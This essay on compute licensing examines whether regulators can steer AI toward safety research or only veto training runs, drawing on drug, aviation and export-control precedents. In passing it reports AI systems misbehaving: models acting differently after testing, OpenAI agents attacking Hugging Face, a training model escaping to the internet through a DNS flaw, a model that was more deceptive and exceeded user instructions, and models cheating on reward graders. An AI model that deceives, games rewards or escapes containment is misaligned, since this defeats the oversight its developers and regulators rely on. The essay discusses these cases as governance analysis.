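# Can compute licensing steer AI development toward safety, or only veto it?

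## What a compute license is, and the difference between permitting and directing

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. It comes from specialized chips, housed by the thousand in data centers. A compute license is official permission that a developer must obtain before using more than a set amount of compute for a stated purpose, usually training a new model. The licensor is the public body that grants, refuses or withdraws the license and sets its conditions.

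Proposals for compute licenses were circulating by 2023. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes their purpose as letting governments act on the riskiest AI systems before anyone has built them. Critics objected that licensing would keep out competitors, centralize power and invite regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies come to control their regulator. In the United States, federal safeguards for advanced AI were still mostly voluntary in late 2026, according to Tam's *United States*.

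Much of the debate concerns whether a public body should have the power to stop a training run. A less familiar question is whether that body could do more, such as move compute toward safety research, meaning work intended to produce knowledge or methods that make AI systems safer.

### Why regulators take an interest in compute

Building AI takes data, algorithms, compute and people who know how to combine them. A training run is the computation that produces a model or trains it further. During the run, chips process a large body of data and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights. The size of the run is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it performs, which grows with the number of weights, the amount of data and the number of passes over that data.

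Larger training runs produce better models quite predictably. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which describe how a language model's error in predicting the next word falls smoothly as compute, data and model size increase. Particular skills are harder to forecast and can appear abruptly, although some researchers attribute this to how tests are scored. A regulator can therefore use the size of a run to estimate roughly how capable a model will be in general, but can infer much less about its specific skills.

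Developers responded to this regularity by spending more. The compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023, growing by a factor of 350 million. The computing power a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years over the same period, accounting for less than a hundredfold increase. Sastry and colleagues attribute the rest to investment in ever larger clusters of chips. When they wrote, only tens of organizations were working at the frontier.

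They give four reasons why a government can get hold of compute more easily than of data, algorithms or talent:

- Large clusters are detectable. One that Amazon's cloud business announced in 2023, with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking.
- Compute is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can cut a user off, and two users cannot have the same computing power at the same moment. A published algorithm spreads at almost no cost, as the US government discovered in the 1970s when it failed to restrict the RSA encryption method.
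- Compute is quantifiable. Officials can count chips and look up their speed, and cloud companies already bill many customers by the chip-hour.
- Few firms supply it. In 2024 the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

These properties help a licensor learn how much compute exists and who holds it, but they reveal little about what the compute is for. A chip receives very low-level instructions, and an outsider cannot easily infer the purpose of the work from them. A data center that trains a commercial chatbot may look much like one that runs experiments on how to control chatbots. This matters a great deal to a licensor that wants more safety research, though it hardly matters to one that only wants to stop oversized runs.

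### One application, from filing to decision

*Certified Safe* (2024) contains a detailed licensing scheme, adapted from the way the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. The scheme is a form of approval regulation, in which nobody may carry out an activity until a regulator has reviewed evidence and allowed it.

Under the scheme, a developer must obtain a Training Authorization before starting any training run that uses more compute than the licensing threshold. This document records the details of the model, a timetable, estimates of how the model's capabilities will develop during training, and proof that the agreed safety and security measures are in place. An essay in the magazine Asterisk, whose author worked at the AI company Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, suggests also including the previous model's evaluation results and the evaluations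 the developer plans to run on the new one. The data center could file its own declaration as a check on the developer's.

The regulator then decides whether the run may lawfully begin. If it approves, training starts under monitoring, and during the run the two sides settle what the finished model must pass. The regulator lists the requirements, and the developer plans a set of experiments to meet each one. The experiments take place after training. If the results satisfy the requirements, the regulator sets the terms on which the developer may deploy the model and the safety measures it must maintain afterwards.

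Only the Training Authorization is strictly a compute license, since everything after it governs the release of a product. It covers only part of the world's AI compute, because most of that compute runs finished models for users (Amazon's cloud business once estimated the share at 90 percent of its own workload). *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) distinguishes regulating training from regulating the possession of large computing facilities, which a government could do instead, regardless of how the owners use them.

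A license may be purely legal, in which case a developer that ignores it risks fines, prosecution, the loss of its chips or a forced end to the run. Engineers have also proposed building the license into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that could not carry out a very large training run without a cryptographic license from some authority. The authority could grant the license after an audit, give it an expiry date, and effectively revoke it by not renewing it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) sets out a design in which a digital key unlocks a fixed number of operations, after which the chip slows down or stops until its operator gets another key. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues considered enforcement through hardware highly speculative and warned that attackers might use a remote shut-off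 against the computers it was meant to control.

### From permitting to directing

In permissive licensing, the licensor only approves or rejects the projects that applicants propose. In directive licensing, it also influences what people do, through conditions, selection among applicants, prices or orders. These are two ends of a scale, and one licensor could work at several points along it.

| Step | What the licensor does | Example |
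|---|---|---|
| Bare yes or no | Accepts or rejects a project as filed | An authority signs, or declines to sign, a single training run |
| Yes with conditions | Accepts a project if the applicant changes it or adds to it | A developer must submit audit results before it gets large-scale cloud compute |
| Selection among applicants | Chooses who receives compute when there is too little for everyone | A public computing center picks among research projects |
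| Payment | Makes the work that it wants cheaper | Subsidized compute for AI systems that defend against cyberattacks |
| Direct order | Decides what comes first | A government orders chips, and the supplier must serve that order ahead of other customers |

Sastry and colleagues discuss versions of all these examples, but they do not arrange them on a scale or present most of them as licensing. The last example is based on the Defense Production Act, a US law that lets the Department of Defense place orders for standard products and have them filled "first in line".

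Each step from vetoing toward directing requires something that a plain veto does not. A condition works only if the applicant wants the license enough to accept it. Selection requires scarcity, because a licensor that approves every sound project has nothing to choose between. Payment requires money or chips, and a license provides neither, so its holder still has to buy or rent the compute. An order requires the legal power to compel someone who never applied for anything.

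License conditions can be hard to classify as permitting or directing. Requiring a developer to protect its model's weights against theft is close to permitting, because it changes how the developer carries out its own project. The same license can also require the developer to spend part of its compute on safety research, which is closer to directing because it adds work the developer had not proposed.

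### Vetoes enforce, steering allocates

Sastry and colleagues group the uses of compute in governance into three capacities. Visibility is the ability to know who develops and uses AI, and how. Allocation is the ability to influence the direction of AI development by changing how capabilities are distributed among actors and projects. Enforcement is the ability to prevent or respond to rule violations.

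In this scheme, vetoes over training runs and cloud access that depends on an audit count as enforcement, while subsidies and public computing centers count as allocation. When a licensor refuses a run, it applies a rule to one project, but the chips stay with their owner, who may rent them to another customer for any lawful purpose. Steering also means having a say in how the chips are used next.

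The paper acknowledges that these categories overlap. A regulator that withholds compute from a company because it broke the rules is using allocation to enforce them. Allocation and enforcement also both depend on visibility, because a licensor cannot refuse compute to a company it doesn't know is seeking it.

Sastry and colleagues argue for allocation but call it "a blunt tool for public policy". It works only if officials know in advance which actors or projects are likely to do good or harm, and can direct compute to some and keep it from others. But most users do a mix of beneficial, harmless and harmful work, and determined users find ways around restrictions. Extra compute also achieves little where too few people can use it well. In a shorter summary, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call enforcement "blunt" too, because both allocation and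 enforcement act well before the harm or benefit in question.

Poor foresight is still a bigger handicap for steering than for vetoing. Choosing which research projects to support requires predicting which will succeed, whereas a licensor can refuse a project by finding that it fails a standard written beforehand. That standard may be bad, and the Asterisk essay acknowledges that a compute regime is "only as good as the standards it enforces". The objection to steering is weaker if the licensor steers broadly, because a body that moves compute toward safety research as a whole doesn't have to predict which projects will succeed, although it does have to tell safety research from other work.

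### Three aims

People who favor compute licensing may have quite different goals for it, and a regime that achieves one can fail at the others.

One aim of a compute license is to make the licensed project safer. A license achieves this if the project does less harm than the version the developer would have built without one. A regulator can judge this from evidence about a single model, such as how well the developer guards the weights, what the evaluations found, and what the developer changed as a result.

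Another aim is to slow all projects. Licensing serves this aim only if it delays the date at which developers, taken together, reach a given level of capability. Refusing one application may not cause that delay, since competitors at home or abroad may carry on, and Sastry and colleagues note that others need not match a pause by one company. Tools designed for this aim, such as a quota on chip production or a government reserve of chips, act on the total supply of compute and need not judge individual projects on their merits.

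A third aim is to produce more safety research. Measuring progress toward it means estimating how much research happens only because the licensor intervened. Counting the research that license holders do is not enough, because some of them would have done it anyway.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from US lawmakers Sanders and Casar, aims both to slow AI development and to make projects safer. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would then monitor AI systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise their removal. The lawmakers' summary of the bill includes no measure to fund or require safety research. A pause might still give such research time to catch up, if somebody funds it and does the work in the meantime.

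Making one project safer is also different from producing safety research. A developer that locks away its model's weights protects that model but teaches nobody else anything, while another may publish excellent research and release a badly guarded product. Some work is hard to classify. Developers use human feedback to train models to give fewer harmful answers, but Sastry and colleagues list the same technique among those that make models more useful and capable. If a licensor counted it as safety research, it would also be supporting capability, but leaving it out would exclude a method for making models less harmful.

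## What approval and refusal alone can achieve

A licensor that can only approve or refuse still influences projects it never sees, because developers who need a license design their projects to get one. The extent of this influence depends on what developers can do without a license and what evidence the licensor accepts as proof of safety.

### Four plans and a risk limit

A hypothetical developer has a large stock of chips and four possible plans for using them. The numbers are also hypothetical. Earnings are in arbitrary units, and risk is the probability that a plan causes serious harm.

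| Plan | Earnings | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| A: the most capable model, with few safeguards | 100 | 10% |
| B: a similar model with more safeguards | 80 | 4% |
| C: a limited model with heavy safeguards | 40 | 1% |
| D: safety research only | A loss | Close to zero |

The developer also has an outside option, which is whatever it does if it gets no license. It might drop the project, train a smaller model that needs no license, or move abroad. Suppose the outside option earns it 60.

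Without licensing, the developer chooses Plan A, which has a 10% risk. If a licensor refuses every project with a risk above 5%, the developer submits Plan B instead, which has a 4% risk. The licensor has reduced the risk without refusing any application, so the number of refusals is a poor measure of what a veto achieves.

If the licensor lowers the limit to 2%, Plan C would pass, but it earns 20 less than the outside option, so the developer files nothing. The licensor gets Plan C only if somebody pays the developer more than 20 to choose it, or if the outside option becomes worth less than 40. No risk limit can produce Plan C by itself, because a limit of 10% or more leads to Plan A, a limit between 4% and 10% leads to Plan B, and with any limit below 4% the developer files nothing.

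The developer picks the highest-earning plan within the risk limit and files it only if it earns more than the outside option. The limit removes plans but doesn't make any remaining plan more profitable. So although Plan D would pass under any limit, a developer that cares only about earnings would leave its chips switched off rather than file it.

A veto can still reduce the subsidy needed for safer work. Without licensing, a payment for choosing Plan C must exceed 60, because the developer gives up Plan A. The payment must exceed 40 under a 5% limit, and only 20 under a 2% limit. A government that plans to subsidize safer projects therefore has a reason to restrict riskier ones too.

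The stricter limit is not always safer. A 2% limit eliminates the risk from this developer if it responds by abandoning AI, but doubles the risk compared with Plan B if it moves abroad and runs a project with an 8% risk. Real developers can also adjust their safeguards in small steps, and a yes-or-no rule gives them no reason to do more than the limit requires. Under a 5% limit, many projects would probably end up with risks just below 5%.

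### Bargaining with a veto

Political scientists study similar situations as veto bargaining. In Romer and Rosenthal's 1978 model, a committee proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending returns to a fixed fallback level. Voters accept any budget that they like at least as much as the fallback, so the committee proposes whichever of these budgets it likes best. The worse the fallback is for the voters, the wider the range of budgets the committee can get them to accept.

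In compute licensing, the developer takes the committee's role and the licensor takes the voters'. The fallback is what the developer would do without a license. This matters most if the licensor has discretion over each case. Suppose again that a refused developer would go abroad and run a project with an 8% risk. A licensor that has announced a 2% limit but wants the lowest risk it can get should still approve Plan B at 4%. The developer can predict this, so it ignores the limit and files Plan B.

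A strict limit can be made credible if the law denies the licensor any discretion, or if the licensor accepts a bad result in one case to influence the next. Charles Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* (2000), a study of US presidents and Congress, describes the second tactic. Congress often changes bills because it expects a veto, so presidents can influence bills without vetoing them. But Congress doesn't know exactly what a president will accept, so a president sometimes vetoes a tolerable bill to look more demanding and win concessions later. A licensor that expects to deal with the same few developers every year could do the same.

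Unlike the president, who can read the same bill as Congress, a licensor usually knows much less about a project than its developer does. Without good evidence, the licensor cannot tell Plan A from Plan B, and the developer has a strong incentive to describe A as B. Regulators deal with this by requiring tests.

### How the FDA turned a veto into influence over research

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell, and proposals for AI licensing often use it as a model. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that its core is mandatory testing combined with a veto. The two powers reinforce each other. Companies follow the regulator's testing instructions because they need the results to get approval. They also test more than they otherwise would, since the regulator is likely to demand stronger evidence than they would need to convince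 themselves. Most of the cost of such a regime comes from these tests rather than the final decision.

A veto can produce research that nobody would otherwise have done, but the company chooses the product that the research is about.

Carpenter's earlier history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power* (2010), distinguishes three forms of regulatory power:

- Directive power is the ability to give orders, for example to tell a company to change a label. This is narrower than directive licensing.
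- Gatekeeping power is the ability to keep a product off the market. Much of its effect comes from what companies do in anticipation.
- Conceptual power is the ability to shape the terms and methods that other people use, such as what researchers mean by an "effective" drug and how they set out to prove it.

A licensor that can only approve or refuse has gatekeeping power by definition. The FDA's history suggests that such a licensor can also gain conceptual power if it controls what counts as proof.

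The FDA began without a veto over drugs. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect and remove medicines only after they were on sale. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, after checking its flavor, appearance and fragrance. It contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people, as *Certified Safe* recounts. A law passed the next year required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug and gave the FDA 60 days to object. Amendments in 1962 also required companies to prove effectiveness with "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled investigations, so doctors' favorable impressions were not enough.

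This standard influenced how companies organize research. Typically, Phase I trials test for basic toxicity in people without the disease, and Phase II and III trials test safety and effectiveness in patients. Carpenter and Ezell note that work on cancer treatments, especially at the National Cancer Institute, was critical to the FDA's thinking about phased trials. The agency had a developing science to draw on, and its veto gave companies a strong reason to adopt that science.

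Evidence standards can influence which diseases companies study. If a company has to show that patients live longer, it may need to follow them for many years. In some fields, regulators instead accept a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement, such as tumor growth, that tends to correlate with the outcome people care about. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), Budish, Roin and Williams found that private cancer research favors late-stage disease, where trials are shorter, over early treatment and prevention. They attributed this partly to the fixed length of patents and considered surrogate endpoints as one remedy. A regulator that accepts a faster measurement can thus make a neglected line of research more attractive to companies without funding it. However, a treatment may improve the measurement without helping patients, and experts still disagree about how often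 to rely on surrogates.

The FDA's leverage falls sharply once it approves a drug. For drugs approved in 2008, companies had committed to 85 further studies. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments and submitted another 8 for review, according to figures that Carpenter and Ezell cite. A licensor that wants research from an applicant should therefore ask for it before granting the license, or keep a credible power to withdraw the license. Separate US laws on pediatric drug research go beyond approval and refusal by requiring or rewarding particular studies.

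### What carries over to AI

The AI industry resembles the drug industry in some ways. Few companies can afford to train frontier models, and the largest training runs are hard to hide, so a regulator may be able to track them all. A company that wants to keep releasing new models also has a reason to stay on good terms with its regulator, as drug companies do.

Other features of drug regulation do not transfer easily to AI. A drug regulator approves a particular molecule, which stays the same after approval. But other people can retrain an AI model or connect it to software that gives it new abilities, and it is hard to say when the result becomes a new product. These changes also make it difficult to combine evidence. Thousands of patients may take the same drug, but data about one version of a model may be of little use in judging another.

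Measuring the risk is harder still. Drug regulators know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can use large samples to estimate how often they occur. Carpenter and Ezell point out that AI has no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. Some possible harms have no known probability, and others may not have occurred to anyone yet. The 5% and 2% limits in the four-plan example apply to a risk that no regulator can currently calculate with any confidence. A licensor would have to apply its limit to something it can measure, such as a test score, and developers would then design their projects to pass the test.

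Current tests have serious weaknesses. In red-teaming, testers attack a model to find flaws, but they mostly try scenarios people have already imagined. Financial regulators' stress tests before the 2008 crisis similarly did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave well during testing and differently afterwards.

Refusing approval protects the public less with AI than with drugs. A rejected drug can sit on a shelf without much danger to the public, but thieves can steal the weights of an unreleased model, and its developer can use it internally. This is an argument for requiring approval before training as well as before release. It became stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during internal testing.

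Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval regulation of AI may not exist yet. They consider enforcement and the lack of good risk measures the largest obstacles, but regard neither as permanent. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and lighter rules on reporting and testing could help AI regulators learn. They acknowledge that a catastrophe could happen while regulators are still learning.

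AI testing has few settled methods, which both limits and helps a licensor that hopes to steer research. If the licensor demands proof that nobody knows how to provide, the license becomes a ban. But its early decisions about evidence could strongly affect which measurement problems developers try to solve.

### The research that an aviation-style license would require

*Certified Safe* is specific enough to show which problems those might be. Its approval procedure applies to training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

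The capability forecasts in a developer's application must cover several points during training, each with a margin of error and a justification. During the run, the developer tests saved versions of the model and compares the results with the forecasts. If the results fall outside the margin, the developer has to revise the later forecasts and may have to strengthen its safety and security measures. The regulator's board can also pause the run. It might do so if a model matched the best existing systems a third of the way through training and seemed likely to improve much further.

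If a developer predicts too much capability, it pays for precautions it does not need, and if it predicts too little, it risks a pause. Developers therefore have a direct interest in research on forecasting capabilities, including the sudden appearance of new skills. Better forecasts would help regulators decide which runs need close attention, but they would also help companies plan more capable models.

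The procedure's list of requirements for release creates further demand for research. Aviation rules can be extremely precise. One requires emergency lighting to last at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing, and the Airbus A380 had to meet 32 special conditions on top of the standard rules. *Certified Safe* recommends that AI requirements also be specific and testable, and that together they cover all the important risks. It gives only examples of such requirements, such as a low rate of harmful answers on a test for social bias.

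Every requirement on such a list needs a test that reliably shows whether a model meets it. Where no such test exists, somebody has to invent one. Developers would also have to work on capability elicitation, which means finding ways to bring out the most dangerous things a model can do, because passing a test that misses a dangerous ability is very little evidence of safety. The regulator would repeat a sample of the experiments and could keep some of its own tests secret, so that developers would find it harder to train models specifically to pass them.

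Some safety research would get no help from this procedure. Studying why models learn to deceive people, or how to control systems several generations away, does not help a developer get a license unless a requirement depends on the answer. Developers could also keep much of what they learn confidential. The regulator could spread some of it by publishing guidance on accepted tests, as aviation regulators do, but that guidance would mostly explain how to pass them.

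The rules might even discourage developers from repairing a faulty model. If a model fails a requirement, the developer can change the model or ask to release it under tighter restrictions. Changing the model means repeating much of the testing, so *Certified Safe* advises avoiding it where possible. Tighter restrictions may well make the product safe enough, but researchers learn less from them about how to fix the underlying fault.

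Regulators may also mistake a long list for a complete one. *Certified Safe* suggests relying more on general principles at first, while models remain poorly understood. A developer would then have to argue that its evidence satisfies those principles.

### Safety cases before training continues

Such an argument is called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developing a model as well as deploying it. The developer divides a broad claim, such as "this model cannot escape from our test environment," into smaller claims and supports each with evidence.

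A safety case gives the developer more freedom to choose its evidence than a fixed list of tests does. A company with a promising new method can use it without waiting for the regulator to write it into a rule. But the licensor needs enough expertise to find the gaps in an argument that the applicant designed to persuade it.

The timing of the requirement affects what research it can produce. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes a regime in which a developer must make a safety case for release before development begins. The model doesn't exist yet, so the evidence has to come from earlier models, forecasts and the planned safeguards. US nuclear regulation splits the decision into a permit to build a reactor and a license to operate it. A similar split for AI would let the regulator examine the finished model too.

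OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when an automatic or human grader judges that it has succeeded. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behavior emerges as models become more capable.

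The proposed safeguards concern alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If a licensor adopted them as requirements, applicants would have to work on several difficult problems:

- They would need to find training tasks that models can complete by cheating, and stop rewarding the cheating.
- They would have to measure how often a model recognizes that someone is testing it, and set a level at which the run must stop.
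- They would use partly trained models to attack their own sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and then repair the weaknesses.
- They would need monitors that catch nearly all harmful actions and can pause a run automatically.

OpenAI also recommends hiding a model's written reasoning from automated graders. Otherwise the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, and monitors could no longer rely on that reasoning to detect bad intentions.

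These problems affect every company that trains advanced models, so some of the solutions would be useful beyond the run that prompted them. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out internal and public deployment. *Certified Safe* would put more pressure on developers to forecast capabilities and test finished models, while OpenAI's proposal would direct more effort to containment and monitoring. A licensor choosing between them would influence the research agenda even if all it did was approve or refuse.

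The licensor could obtain only a limited amount of research this way. Evidence requirements make a small part of Plan D a cost of Plan B. In the earlier example, Plan B earns 80 and the outside option earns 60, so the developer will leave if the required evidence costs more than 20. Within that limit, the developer will look for the cheapest evidence the licensor accepts.

### Whether refusal frees resources for safety

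Supporters of a strict veto can also argue that stopping a training run would make available for safety work the chips, engineers and months that the run would have used. The closest recent evidence comes from pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, but all of these pauses were voluntary and none followed a licensor's refusal.

In August, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning aimed at new releases for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until August 28, as it reported in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. About 150 Anthropic engineers also moved to different work.

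OpenAI stopped again in September, suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, as reported in IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A model in training had exploited a mistake in the system that looks up internet addresses and gained limited access to the internet.

The engineers are the best evidence that a pause can free up resources. When a safety problem stops a company from training, solving it becomes more valuable, so the company has a reason to put more people on it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes extensive work of this kind since the July attack. The company rebuilt its research systems to cut models off from the internet and had teams of its strongest models try to break out. It also built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, IT之家 reported.

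Most of this work protects OpenAI's own training runs. That is valuable, particularly after two serious failures, but it does more to make one company's projects safe than to produce research that others can use. The theory of the veto would predict this, since a company barred from training will do the work that allows it to resume.

The argument is weaker for compute. A company pays most of the cost of its chips whether or not it uses them, so it will look for the most valuable use that the pause still allows. It could run safety experiments, but it could also serve customers or train other models. Showing that a pause moved compute to safety research would require a record of how the company used its chips before and during the pause, because the pause's length doesn't indicate how they were used.

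A pause can interrupt safety research. OpenAI's September pause covered evaluation as well as training, and Anthropic stopped some evaluations in August. Researchers need to run advanced models to find out how they fail. A refusal that covers every use of a dangerous model will therefore stop some experiments that could make it safer, unless the licensor exempts them.

Refusing to release a product does not necessarily redirect the resources behind it either. OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to exceed the user's instructions. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning and future products.

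The eleven days gained are also short compared with a frontier training run, which typically lasts several months. Competitors do not have to stop either. Commenting on the canceled release, thezvi noted that it left Anthropic in a strong position and urged the company to hold back its own next models in return.

We cannot tell from these cases what a compulsory refusal would do. OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to stop and when to resume, and both had reasons to improve their safeguards whether they paused or not. OpenAI is also judging its own policy when it says its new requirements slow releases but give it more confidence in moving forward. A developer that disagreed with a licensor might use the same months to challenge the refusal legally or set up in a data center in another country, instead of improving its safeguards.

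## How governments have used licenses over chips and models

In 2026, American developers still needed no federal permission to start a large training run in the United States, so the country has no experience with compute licensing in the strict sense.

Export licenses are the closest substitute for compute licenses. The US Commerce Department has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in June 2026 it applied export controls to two AI models. These controls govern where chips and models go and who may use them. They also give some idea of what officials ask for when companies need their approval.

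### A training license that applied only abroad

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI diffusion rule. It required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, but exempted many buyers. Data-center companies could apply for an approved status that let them receive chips in bulk if they accepted a long list of conditions.

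The text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) included a condition that came very close to being a compute license. An approved company needed authorization from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, to train certain advanced models outside the United States and 18 allies. It also needed authorization to rent out compute for such training to customers based outside those countries.

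According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's guide *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), the condition applied to models that took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train and whose developers kept the weights private. Companies could retrain an existing model without asking permission if they used no more than 25% of its original training compute. They could also run finished models for customers.

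A developer would have needed official permission before a large training run, but the condition set no safety standard for the run. Whether a company had to apply depended on where the chips were and where the customer was based. An American developer could train the same model in Texas or the Netherlands without applying. The condition could affect where frontier training took place, and "keeping frontier training at home" was one of the aims in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

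### Steering by quota and ratio

The diffusion rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy chips almost without restriction. Officials would normally refuse licenses for China, Russia and about twenty other countries of concern. Most of the world fell in between, including Israel, Singapore and several members of NATO and the European Union. According to Gibson Dunn, Washington considered the countries in this middle group to have controls on chips and compute that were too weak.

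Buyers in the middle group faced several limits, which the White House expressed in numbers of advanced chips:

- Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no license and did not count toward any quota.
- Each country had a quota of about 50,000 chips for 2025 to 2027. The bureau would normally approve applications within the quota and refuse any above it.
- A government could double its country's quota by aligning its policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States.
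- A company with approved status could acquire up to 320,000 chips over two years, outside the country's quota.

The limits for approved companies rose every quarter. The bureau set them to match computing clusters about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size it expected the most advanced models to need. It aimed to control how far other countries lagged behind the frontier, regardless of how safe any model was.

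American cloud companies could obtain a higher status that replaced fixed quotas with ratios. A company with this status had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could place at most a quarter outside the 19 listed countries, and at most 7% in any one country outside the list.

Suppose one of these companies owns a million chips of equal power. It must keep at least 500,000 in the United States and can place no more than 250,000 outside the listed countries, with at most 70,000 in any one unlisted country. To use its full allowance, it would have to build in at least four unlisted countries. After that, it would have to add three chips in the listed countries for every further chip it placed outside them.

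A ratio lets the licensor influence much more than the activity that needs approval. The company applies because it wants to build data centers abroad, but the terms cover all its chips, including those it bought and installed at home. Gibson Dunn found no precedent in US export rules for a requirement on where computing power is located.

A licensor could use the same arithmetic to require a company to devote a certain share of its compute to safety research, but compliance would be harder to check. Approved companies had to report twice a year how many chips they had in each facility. A licensor can tell from such a count whether half of the chips are in the United States, but not whether a tenth of them are running safety experiments.

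The remaining conditions required every approved data center to have round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Independent assessors had to certify its cybersecurity each year. Companies had to end their dependence on certain Chinese equipment, and they were responsible for keeping their chips from supporting censorship or unlawful surveillance. The bureau regulated matters far removed from the shipment of chips, but it did not ask for any safety research.

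The rule also barred officials from adding requirements beyond the published list when they approved an application for the higher status. This protected companies from arbitrary demands, but a licensor that later wanted to require safety research would have had to amend the rule first.

### Withdrawal by press release

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the diffusion rule. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The bureau promised to repeal the rule formally and replace it.

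A year later, the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the department had not taken the steps needed to repeal it. The office also concluded that the department's announcement that it would not enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

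The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the diffusion rule, because the rule remained legally in effect and the statute of limitations for violations is five years. In May 2026, U.S. law therefore still required permission for some training runs abroad, although the government had promised not to enforce that requirement.

Since the quotas and ratios never applied in practice, we cannot know whether they would have kept frontier training in the United States and allied countries. Some companies may have adjusted their plans between January and May 2025, but a new administration was already reviewing the policy. The episode shows more clearly that such conditions may not last. A data center operates for many years, so a company choosing where to build one has little reason to give much weight to a condition that the next government may drop.

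### Selling the H200 to China

The Trump administration then used export licenses for different purposes. In December 2025 it announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and that AMD could sell a comparable chip, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to an analysis on the legal news site JD Supra. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security had normally refused to license exports of such chips to China.

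The new policy appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, 2026. Officials now decide case by case if the exporter certifies that it meets a series of conditions:

- Exports to China must not delay any American customer's order for advanced chips. They must also not take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
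- The total computing power of the chips sent to China must not exceed half of what the company has shipped to American users of the same product.
- The chips must not go to military users or support work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The buyer must screen people who would use the chips remotely, and the exporter must list intended remote users with ties to China, Russia and several other countries.
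- A buyer that rents out the chips must not pass on model weights trained on them to anyone the application did not name, unless the bureau agrees.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment to confirm that the chips match their description.

The first two conditions steer chip sales within the United States as well as exports. American customers get priority, much as the Department of Defense does when it places orders under the Defense Production Act. A company can send China up to half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to American users, so one that has shipped 400,000 at home can export 200,000. A manufacturer that wants to sell more in China therefore has a reason to supply the American market first.

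Under the testing condition, laboratories measure the chips' speed, memory and connections to make sure that an exporter does not ship hardware more powerful than it declared. This has little to do with AI safety, and nobody has to test the models that Chinese companies train on the chips.

The condition on model weights is closer to what a compute licensor would want, because it applies to the models trained on the exported chips. The exporter obtains promises from the buyer, and the bureau holds the exporter to them. A licensor could ask for safety evaluations of the model in the same way. But it would depend on the chip seller to find out what a foreign customer does, and the seller has a financial incentive not to check too closely.

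The January rule does not mention the 25% fee, but JD Supra's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* argues that the rule and a new tariff on advanced semiconductors together give the government a direct financial benefit from the sales. The tariff exempts some imports to support American data centers and start-ups, so it too favors domestic users.

If exporters still apply for a license when they must hand over 25% of their revenue, the license is worth at least that much to them. The fee does not affect how anyone uses the chips, but the government could in principle have asked for safety research of similar value instead, leaving aside whether it may legally charge for a license.

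### How companies and buyers responded

It is hard to show what the conditions on chip exports achieved. The bureau forecast that the January rule would bring in 100 more license applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when officials consider each case than when they refuse by default. This suggests that much of the earlier policy's effect was to deter companies from applying.

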